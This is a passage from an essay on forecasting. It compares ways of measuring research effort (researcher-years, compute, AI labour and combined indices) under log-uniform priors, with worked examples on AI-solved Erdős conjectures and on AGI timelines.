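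If a forecaster concluded that compute and AI labour were the right measures of effort because they have grown much faster than the number of mathematicians, the size of her prediction would depend on choices she made already knowing the results.

Suppose we apply the 11% chance per doubling from the earlier calculation to training compute, which has grown fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. An open conjecture would then have a 24% chance of being solved in each year after 2026. But the 11% rate can't be right for the past. The compute of the largest AI training run doubled about 72 times between 1956 and 2026, so at that rate only 1 in 5,000 of the conjectures open in 1956 would still have been open in 2026, and a much larger share of the famous ones remained open.

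If she instead fits the chance per doubling of compute to a solution rate of 0.6% a year over seventy years, that chance falls to about 0.6%, and the yearly chance at the current pace of compute growth is 1.3%. She would then expect 0.2 solutions from Bloom's list in three months.

She can also reproduce the 17 out of 68 exactly, but she needs a log-uniform prior with its ceiling at five times the training compute of August 2026, so that three months of growth cover a quarter of the range. She would then have to expect every conjecture on the list to be resolved by August 2027. She would also have had no reason to choose that ceiling before the results came in.

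Counting AI labour runs into the same difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. At an 11% chance per doubling of total effort, she would expect a 6% success rate if each attempt had raised the total by 42%. She would therefore have to count a few hours of computing as equal to 42% of all the work mathematicians had ever done on the problem. That might be reasonable for a forgotten problem but absurd for a famous one. Either way, she would have calculated the 42% from the success rate she wanted to explain. She would also need a rule for how much of the work behind a general-purpose model to count towards one problem among thousands.

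Spending on the attempts is easier to measure. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models $300 and 72 hours for each of the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets, raised the total cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000 and the number solved from two to five. Spending therefore doubled about three and a half times for three more solutions, or a little over 1% of the remaining conjectures per doubling. Another 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures solved none of them.

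The switch to a newer model mattered at least as much as an elevenfold increase in spending. A forecaster would have had to count both training compute, to capture the effect of the switch, and spending on attempts, to capture the three extra solutions. The figure per doubling is rough because the attempts differed in set-up as well as cost.

The dates of AI solutions also depend on when somebody gives the problems to a model. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, people gave some of the same problems to models that were already on sale, and those models solved them too, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The models had been able to solve these problems for some time, but nobody had used them to do it. World compute had therefore been rising without a matching rise in the effort spent on those problems,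 so measuring effort by world compute would have dated the solutions too early.

For a fair test, the effort measure, the starting amount and the ceiling must be written down before the results arrive. The 51 conjectures on Bloom's list that are still unsolved at the end of October 2026 could be used for such a test. Under the calendar rule, at most one or two of them should be solved in the following year. Under the compute ceiling that reproduces the first 17 solutions, all 51 would have to be solved by August 2027.

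## Choosing or combining measures of effort

A forecaster who chooses her measure of effort after seeing the results can fit almost any record, as the attempts to explain the Erdős solutions showed. The log-uniform prior gives her a criterion for choosing in advance. She should use the measure in which equal proportional increases, early or late, are equally likely to solve the problem. If she counts researcher-years, she should believe that the increase from 1,000 to 2,000 was as likely to solve the problem as a future increase from 100,000 to 200,000. She has to judge the early increase as though she didn't yet know that it had failed.

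More than one measure will meet the criterion, because if a measure meets it, so does any fixed power of that measure. Someone choosing a measure can't check the choice against the history of their own problem, since people solve a problem only once. They need a record of many similar problems or a theory of how effort produces results.

### From a model of research to a measure

Jones's equation, which the AGI forecast borrowed, is one such theory. As explained earlier, it relates progress in technology, A, to the number of researchers, r:

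dA/dt = δ r A^φ

Here δ is a constant and φ measures the effect of past progress. Moving A to one side gives A^(−φ) dA = δ r dt. Adding up r dt over the life of the field gives R, the cumulative researcher-years. For φ below 1, the sum of both sides is

A^(1−φ) = A₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ) δ R

where A₀ is the technology that the field inherited when it began. The inherited term stays fixed while R grows, so eventually it hardly matters, and A then follows the power relation given earlier, in proportion to R^(1/(1−φ)).

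Coefficient Giving leaves out the inherited term by starting its sum in the infinitely distant past. That term can matter a lot in a young field. If φ = 0.5 and the inherited technology is equivalent to 1,000 researcher-years, going from 100 to 200 researcher-years raises A by only 19%, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 nearly quadruples it. A forecaster who accepts the model should therefore expect less from the earliest doublings of effort.

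To get a chance of success from the equation, Coefficient Giving also assumes that each 1% rise in A is equally likely to produce AGI, which means each 1% rise in R has a constant chance too. It defends this assumption by arguing that successive 1% rises in A seem to bring similar amounts of qualitative progress.

Someone could instead assign equal probability to equal absolute increases in A. With φ = 0.5, each doubling of researcher-years would then count for three times as much as all earlier progress, and researcher-years would fail the criterion. The derivation therefore moves the judgement from researcher-years to technology, where people may have better intuitions, but doesn't remove it.

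### Duplicated work

Doubling the number of researchers may not double the progress made in a year, because some of them will try the same things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, represents this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. In Jones's equation, r becomes r^λ, with λ below 1. If the workforce grows at a steady rate, the sum of r^λ over time is eventually proportional to R^λ, so A is proportional to R^(λ/(1−φ)).

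Duplication lowers the exponent in the power law relating technology to researcher-years, so a log-uniform prior on technology is still log-uniform on researcher-years but covers a wider range. Suppose success might require up to 1,000 times today's level of technology, and φ = 0.5. Without duplication, the upper limit is 32 times today's researcher-years, which a field growing 11% a year reaches in 33 years. With duplication (λ = 0.5), the limit is 1,000 times today's researcher-years, which takes 66 years to reach, so the yearly chance of success is half as large.

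Coefficient Giving ignores duplicated work on the grounds that accounting for it wouldn't change the results, but this is right only while growth is steady. A workforce of constant size r working for t years puts in useful effort of r^λ × t. With λ = 0.5, 400 people working for three months therefore make half as much progress as 100 people working for a year, although both groups put in 100 researcher-years. In terms of total researcher-years R, useful effort is R^λ × t^(1−λ), so it also depends on calendar time once we account for duplication.

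Economists can estimate the exponent λ/(1−φ) without knowing λ or φ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the exponent equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, as long as technology grows steadily. They measure AI technology by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute for the same performance. They take both efficiency and research effort to triple each year, which gives an exponent of 1. But published estimates of efficiency growth go up to tenfold a year, which would make the exponent 2.1.

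This calculation assumes Jones's equation and doesn't test it, since any two quantities that grow steadily are related by a power law. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the equation may be badly wrong for inputs that grow by factors of ten, because economists developed it for whole economies, where researcher numbers and productivity grow by a few percent a year.

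### An index of researchers and compute

Most research needs both people and equipment, so a forecaster may prefer to combine them. The simplest combination is a Cobb–Douglas index:

E = L^w × C^(1−w)

Here L is total researcher-years, C is total compute, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms shows that the index's logarithmic growth rate is the weighted average of the inputs' rates. Coefficient Giving suggested defining a trial as a 1% rise in such an index but did not settle how to set the probability of success on the first trial.

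Suppose researcher-years grow 11% a year and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a seventy-year-old field. The logarithmic rates are 0.104 and 0.916, so an index with equal weights grows at 0.510, or 67% a year. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the present index, the chance of success within five years is 5 × 0.510 / ln 1,000, or 37%. This is halfway between the 7.6% for researcher-years and the 66% for compute. When the prior is log-uniform and the ceiling is the same multiple of the present level in each measure, the probability from the index is the weighted average of the separate probabilities, until one of the inputs reaches its ceiling.

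The index therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing a ceiling. It will reach 1,000 times its present value in 13.5 years, when total researcher-years will be about four times today's and total compute about 240,000 times today's. If the forecaster instead converts her ceiling of 1,000 times today's researcher-years into index units, the five-year chance drops back to 7.6%.

She also has to choose the weights, and companies' spending gives her some evidence. If an extra dollar of compute produced more research than an extra dollar of salaries, a company would move money from salaries to compute until an extra dollar produced the same amount of research in either. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company has 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues derive this result and use it to measure the growth of research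 effort. Even if companies choose badly, their spending shows what they believe about their inputs.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of OpenAI's research spending. Using those shares as the weight on compute raises the five-year chance in the example from 37% to between 42% and 52%. The AGI forecast assumes that one doubling of researcher-years is equivalent to five doublings of training compute. That puts five-sixths of the weight on researchers and one-sixth on compute, which lowers the chance to 17%. The spending shares measure what goes into finding better algorithms, while the forecast's weights compare research with the compute used in the largest training run. Anyone building a single index therefore has to choose which kind of compute to count.

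Inside the leading companies, the choice matters much less, because their staff have grown almost as fast as their compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that after November 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold. Research effort then grows between 3.1-fold and 3.3-fold a year across the whole range of spending weights. But OpenAI also builds on outside research, such as work at universities, where researchers and compute have probably grown more slowly. A forecast of what the whole field will achieve should include that work, but nobody has good figures for it.

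Fixed weights also assume that each input keeps the same share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Weights set at the start of the year would have missed this. The forecaster could avoid choosing weights by measuring research spending, adjusted for changes in wages and compute prices. No standard price index fits AI research, though, because the price of compute falls quickly and wages don't.

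### When one input holds the other back

In a Cobb–Douglas index, enough compute can always make up for a shortage of researchers. A more general formula lets this vary:

E = (w L^ρ + (1 − w) C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

σ is the *elasticity of substitution*. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the Cobb–Douglas index. The inputs replace each other easily when σ is above 1, but below 1 they are complements, and the slower-growing input eventually determines how fast the index grows. The next table applies the formula to the same field, with equal weights, both totals set to 1 today and a ceiling at 1,000 times the present index (author's calculation).

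| Elasticity of substitution | Growth of the index in five years | Chance of success within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.7-fold | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 17% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 13-fold | 37% |
| 2.58 | 36-fold | 52% |
| Unlimited | 50-fold | 57% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the index grows 54% in the first year but only 13% in the fifth. By then compute is so plentiful that more of it hardly helps, and the index grows only slightly faster than the number of researcher-years.

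Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used much more of it per researcher. The elasticity is above 1 if a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads companies to use over 1% more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which makes compute a good substitute for researchers.

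They then tried a version in which researchers have to test their ideas in experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. This version measures compute by the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. A single operation has become cheaper, but a frontier experiment has become more expensive. They estimated the elasticity at −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that compute can't replace researchers at all.

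Those two estimates correspond to chances of roughly 52% and 8% in the table. Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, and the data are too weak to settle it. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

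The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes. With an elasticity of zero, yearly research effort then can't grow, so cumulative effort rises only in proportion to calendar time. Under Jones's equation with φ below 1, algorithmic progress should have slowed as a result, but most estimates suggest that efficiency kept growing about threefold a year. Either the ratio changed or researchers became better at learning from small experiments.

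The first version is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, although they report that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which called their earlier findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper.

Even when the elasticity is below 1, software progress may speed up considerably before it reaches the limit set by the bottleneck. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with ρ = −0.2 (an elasticity of 0.83), in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The formula gives 32-fold if labour and compute have equal weights. A limit like this has little effect on a forecast for the next few years but a large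 effect on one that spans many doublings.

The elasticity may also change as researchers adapt. One of the forecasters behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* expects companies with abundant AI labour to move to research that needs fewer large experiments. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few innovations that work best at large scale may account for much of the measured efficiency gain. If so, researchers would need more compute to find and test the next ones. Much of the rest may come from better data, which an index of researchers and compute omits.

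AI labour also makes it harder to separate labour from compute. Whitfill and Wu define labour as human researchers plus the number of AI copies that could do the same work. That number grows with the compute available to run them and with the efficiency of algorithms. They assume that AI contributed nothing before 2025. A forecaster who counts only people today is probably underestimating the growth in labour, but by how much is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported productivity gains from 1.4-fold to fourfold and think the highest is very likely too high.

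An experiment would give better evidence than company accounts. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either alone helped very little but doubling both helped a lot, researchers and compute would be complements.

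### Should compute come first?

Shulman argued in 2021 that AI forecasts should use compute, labour and time together but give compute the most attention. He was commenting on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which argues against forecasts based on the computation in brains and evolution. Compute improves AI directly, he wrote, and also lets researchers run more experiments and use methods that work only at large scale. Compute had grown by many factors of ten, while the labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. He also thought hardware explained more of past progress than growth in labour did.

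Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the best reply that labour determines how fast algorithms improve. Holding labour constant therefore doesn't hold algorithms constant. In Jones's equation, a constant workforce still adds to R every year, and a small proportional rise in R can bring a large rise in A. Comparing the growth of labour with the growth of compute ignores the exponent that relates A to R.

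According to the AGI forecast's figures, researcher-years doubled about 10 times between 1956 and 2020, while the compute of the largest training run doubled about 59 times. If the two kinds of doubling count equally, compute accounts for about 86% of the combined progress. If a doubling of researcher-years counts as much as five doublings of compute, the researchers' contribution equals about 48 doublings of compute, and compute's share falls to about 55%. Shulman could answer that some of the researchers' contribution should be credited to compute, because they found better algorithms by running experiments on better hardware.

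He accepted that when compute and labour grow together, you can't tell from their history which one mattered more, so he relied on tests that combine old and new software with old and new hardware. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described one such test with chess programs. With modern algorithms, a competitor could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. With modern hardware, the same compute would have cost far less than a thousandth as much. By that standard, hardware had improved more than software.

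Christiano added that the answer changes if the target is 2015-level chess. Old algorithms could hardly reach that level with any amount of compute, so software looks far more important for that target. Kosoy similarly asked whether any increase in compute could make a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm makes good use of extra compute only up to some limit, and that new algorithms mainly raise that limit.

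If Xu is right, compute meets the criterion only while researchers keep raising the limit soon enough. Compute would then be a good measure of past effort, because researchers kept up, but a poor guide to what a sudden purchase of chips would achieve. The chess results also count against an index with fixed weights, since the relative value of hardware and software depends on how much more performance has to improve.

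Past forecasts give Shulman some support. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* finds that compute-based forecasts of AGI have done surprisingly well, including two from about 2000 that gave dates in the late 2020s, which haven't passed yet. But in most of the model's simulations, better software accounts for most of the remaining progress. Shulman's case is therefore strong enough to rule out a forecast that ignores compute, but not one that gives researchers and compute equal weight.

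### Averaging over measures

A forecaster who thinks one of two measures is right, but doesn't know which, can average the forecasts they give. If she thinks both inputs matter together, she can combine them in an index instead.

She first weights each measure without considering the record of failure. She then multiplies each weight by the probability of failure up to now under that measure's prior, and scales the results to add up to one. As in the AGI forecast, the measure whose prior gave a higher probability of success by now loses weight.

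Suppose again that the field is seventy years old, and that both inputs have always grown at their present rates. The forecaster uses a log-uniform prior for each input, running from the total at the end of the first year to 1,000 times the present total. Since the first year, total researcher-years have doubled about 14 times and total compute about 92 times. Each is about ten doublings from its ceiling, so the prior chance that the problem would still be unsolved today was 10 in 24 for researcher-years and 10 in 102 for compute. The table starts with equal weights on the two measures (author's calculation).

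| | Researcher-years | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | 50% | 50% |
| Prior chance of seventy years of failure | 42% | 10% |
| Weight today | 81% | 19% |
| Chance of success in the next five years | 7.6% | 66% |
| Weight after five more years of failure | 92% | 8% |

The average chance of success in the next five years is 19%. If she had forgotten to update the weights, it would have been 37%, the same as for the index with equal weights. After ten more years without success, total compute has passed its ceiling, so all the weight in the average is on researcher-years and the yearly chance is 1.8%. The index gives a yearly chance of 28% at that point, because it is only three and a half years from its own ceiling.

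The floors drop out of a forecast from a single log-uniform prior, but they matter when averaging because they affect how surprising the past failure was under each measure, and so how much weight each measure gets. If the forecaster decides that compute was far too small to succeed until ten doublings ago, and moves its floor to that point, compute's weight rises from 19% to 54% and the five-year chance of success rises from 19% to 39%. A forecaster who averages should therefore be able to defend her floors as well as her ceilings.

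### One prior, an average or a range

A forecaster who has good causal reasons to prefer one measure doesn't need to average. She can state her prior in that measure and translate it into the others, as described earlier. If the measures are powers of each other, averaging the translated priors has no effect, because each gives the same forecast.

In the earlier case where compute growth slows after ten years, the two measures still gave different five-year chances after translation, 7.6% for researcher-years and 27% for compute. A simple average of the two is 17%. Updating the weights for past failure, with the same floors as before, lowers the average to 14%.

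She could also avoid choosing weights by reporting the range, as suggested earlier. But a range treats both measures equally even if one has predicted badly, and a funder who must set a budget will have to weight them anyway.

The average is a poor guide for a funder choosing between researchers and chips. In the table's example, about two thirds of the 19% chance comes from the possibility that compute is the right measure, because compute is growing fast. Yet doubling total researcher-years at once, with compute unchanged, would give an 8% chance of success, while doubling total compute alone would give 2%. The funder therefore needs to see the weight and forecast for each measure separately.
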